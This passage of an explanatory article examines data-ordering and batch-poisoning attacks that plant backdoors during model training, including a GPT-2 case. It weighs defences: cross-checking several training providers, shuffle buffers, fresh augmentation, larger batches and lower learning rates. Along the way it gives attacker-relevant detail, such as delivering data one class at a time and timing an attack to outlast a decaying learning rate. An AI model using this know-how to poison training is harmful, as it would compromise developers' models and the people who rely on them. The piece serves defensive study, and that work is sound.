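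In a test where half of the providers planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. It assumes that the providers don't collude, that enough of them are honest and that the malicious ones don't plant the same backdoor. The extra computation depends on how much work the customer duplicates. Sending 10% of the sub-runs to two additional providers would increase the computation by 20%.

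Jia and colleagues cite the data-ordering attack but don't list it among the attacks they tested, and their method may be poorly suited to catching it. They treat data order as one of the random factors that make honest providers' models differ, and use short sub-runs to limit those differences. If every provider shuffles the data independently, the customer has to distinguish the effects of a malicious order from this ordinary variation. The customer could make this easier by giving every provider the same seed, so that the honest ones all follow the same order.

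Comparing the providers' results can't reveal a fault they all share. If the malicious sampler is in the training code the customer sends, or in a library that all the providers use, every provider will train on the data in the same harmful order and return a similar model. An outsider who derived the order independently would catch this.

### Mixing the data again before training

Developers who don't need to prove anything to an outsider can reduce the risk with simpler measures, such as a shuffle buffer. The training program holds incoming examples in memory, draws each batch from them at random and replaces the ones it has drawn with the next to arrive. This protects against an attacker in the storage system, but not against one who controls the training program.

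The buffer must be large compared with the pattern it has to break up. Suppose a storage attacker delivers CIFAR-10 one class at a time, in blocks of 5,000 images. With a buffer of 1,000 images, about 80% of the images in an average batch would still come from the class being delivered. With a buffer of 10,000, the most common class would make up roughly 30% to 40% of each batch, compared with about 10% under a random order. Only a buffer that holds the whole dataset gives a full shuffle.

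Ten thousand CIFAR-10 images take up only about 30 megabytes, but the same number of videos or large photographs could be too big to hold in memory. The figures above are calculated, because the 2021 experiments didn't include a buffer.

A buffer would also disrupt BOB, because it scatters each matched batch across hundreds of later ones. But it can't remove repeated examples or restore ones that never arrive, so an attacker who keeps sending too many images of one class will still shift what the model learns.

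### Fresh groups and fresh augmentation

Developers can also make sure training uses new batches and new crops every epoch, so nobody can replay frozen batches. The 2021 results with fresh data suggest that this would remove most of the damage from reordering but not from reshuffling, although those runs compared two versions of the attack and didn't test a defence.

For programs that divide the data into batches before shuffling, the fix may be a single line that shuffles the data first. The fix is harder where a storage service decodes and crops the images before sending them, as at ByteDance. To control the randomness there, the developer has to move the cropping back to the training machines, which need enough spare processing power to keep the accelerators busy.

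### Larger batches and smaller steps

Larger batches should weaken reordering and white-box BOB, but they give no reliable protection against reshuffling. They also mean fewer updates per epoch. In the 2021 news-classifier experiment, where the victim trained for a single epoch, the unattacked model's accuracy fell from 84% with batches of 32 to 74% with batches of 128. The image classifiers, which trained for longer, lost little or no accuracy. A developer who increases the batch size may need to train for longer or adjust the learning rate.

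Under plain SGD, cutting the learning rate tenfold weakens the effect of order about a hundredfold per epoch, but the model learns more slowly. If the developer trains for ten times as many epochs to compensate, the total effect of order falls only about tenfold, and training takes ten times as much computation.

Smaller steps do little against a replacement attacker who can keep pushing in the same direction for the whole run, but they should help more against one who acts only at the end. Many developers already reduce the learning rate as training proceeds, and Choi and colleagues cut theirs tenfold over their GPT-2 run. With plain SGD, a matched batch served at the end of such a schedule would move the parameters only a tenth as far as it would at the peak rate. The attacker could act earlier, when steps are larger, but the ordinary training that follows might undo the backdoor.
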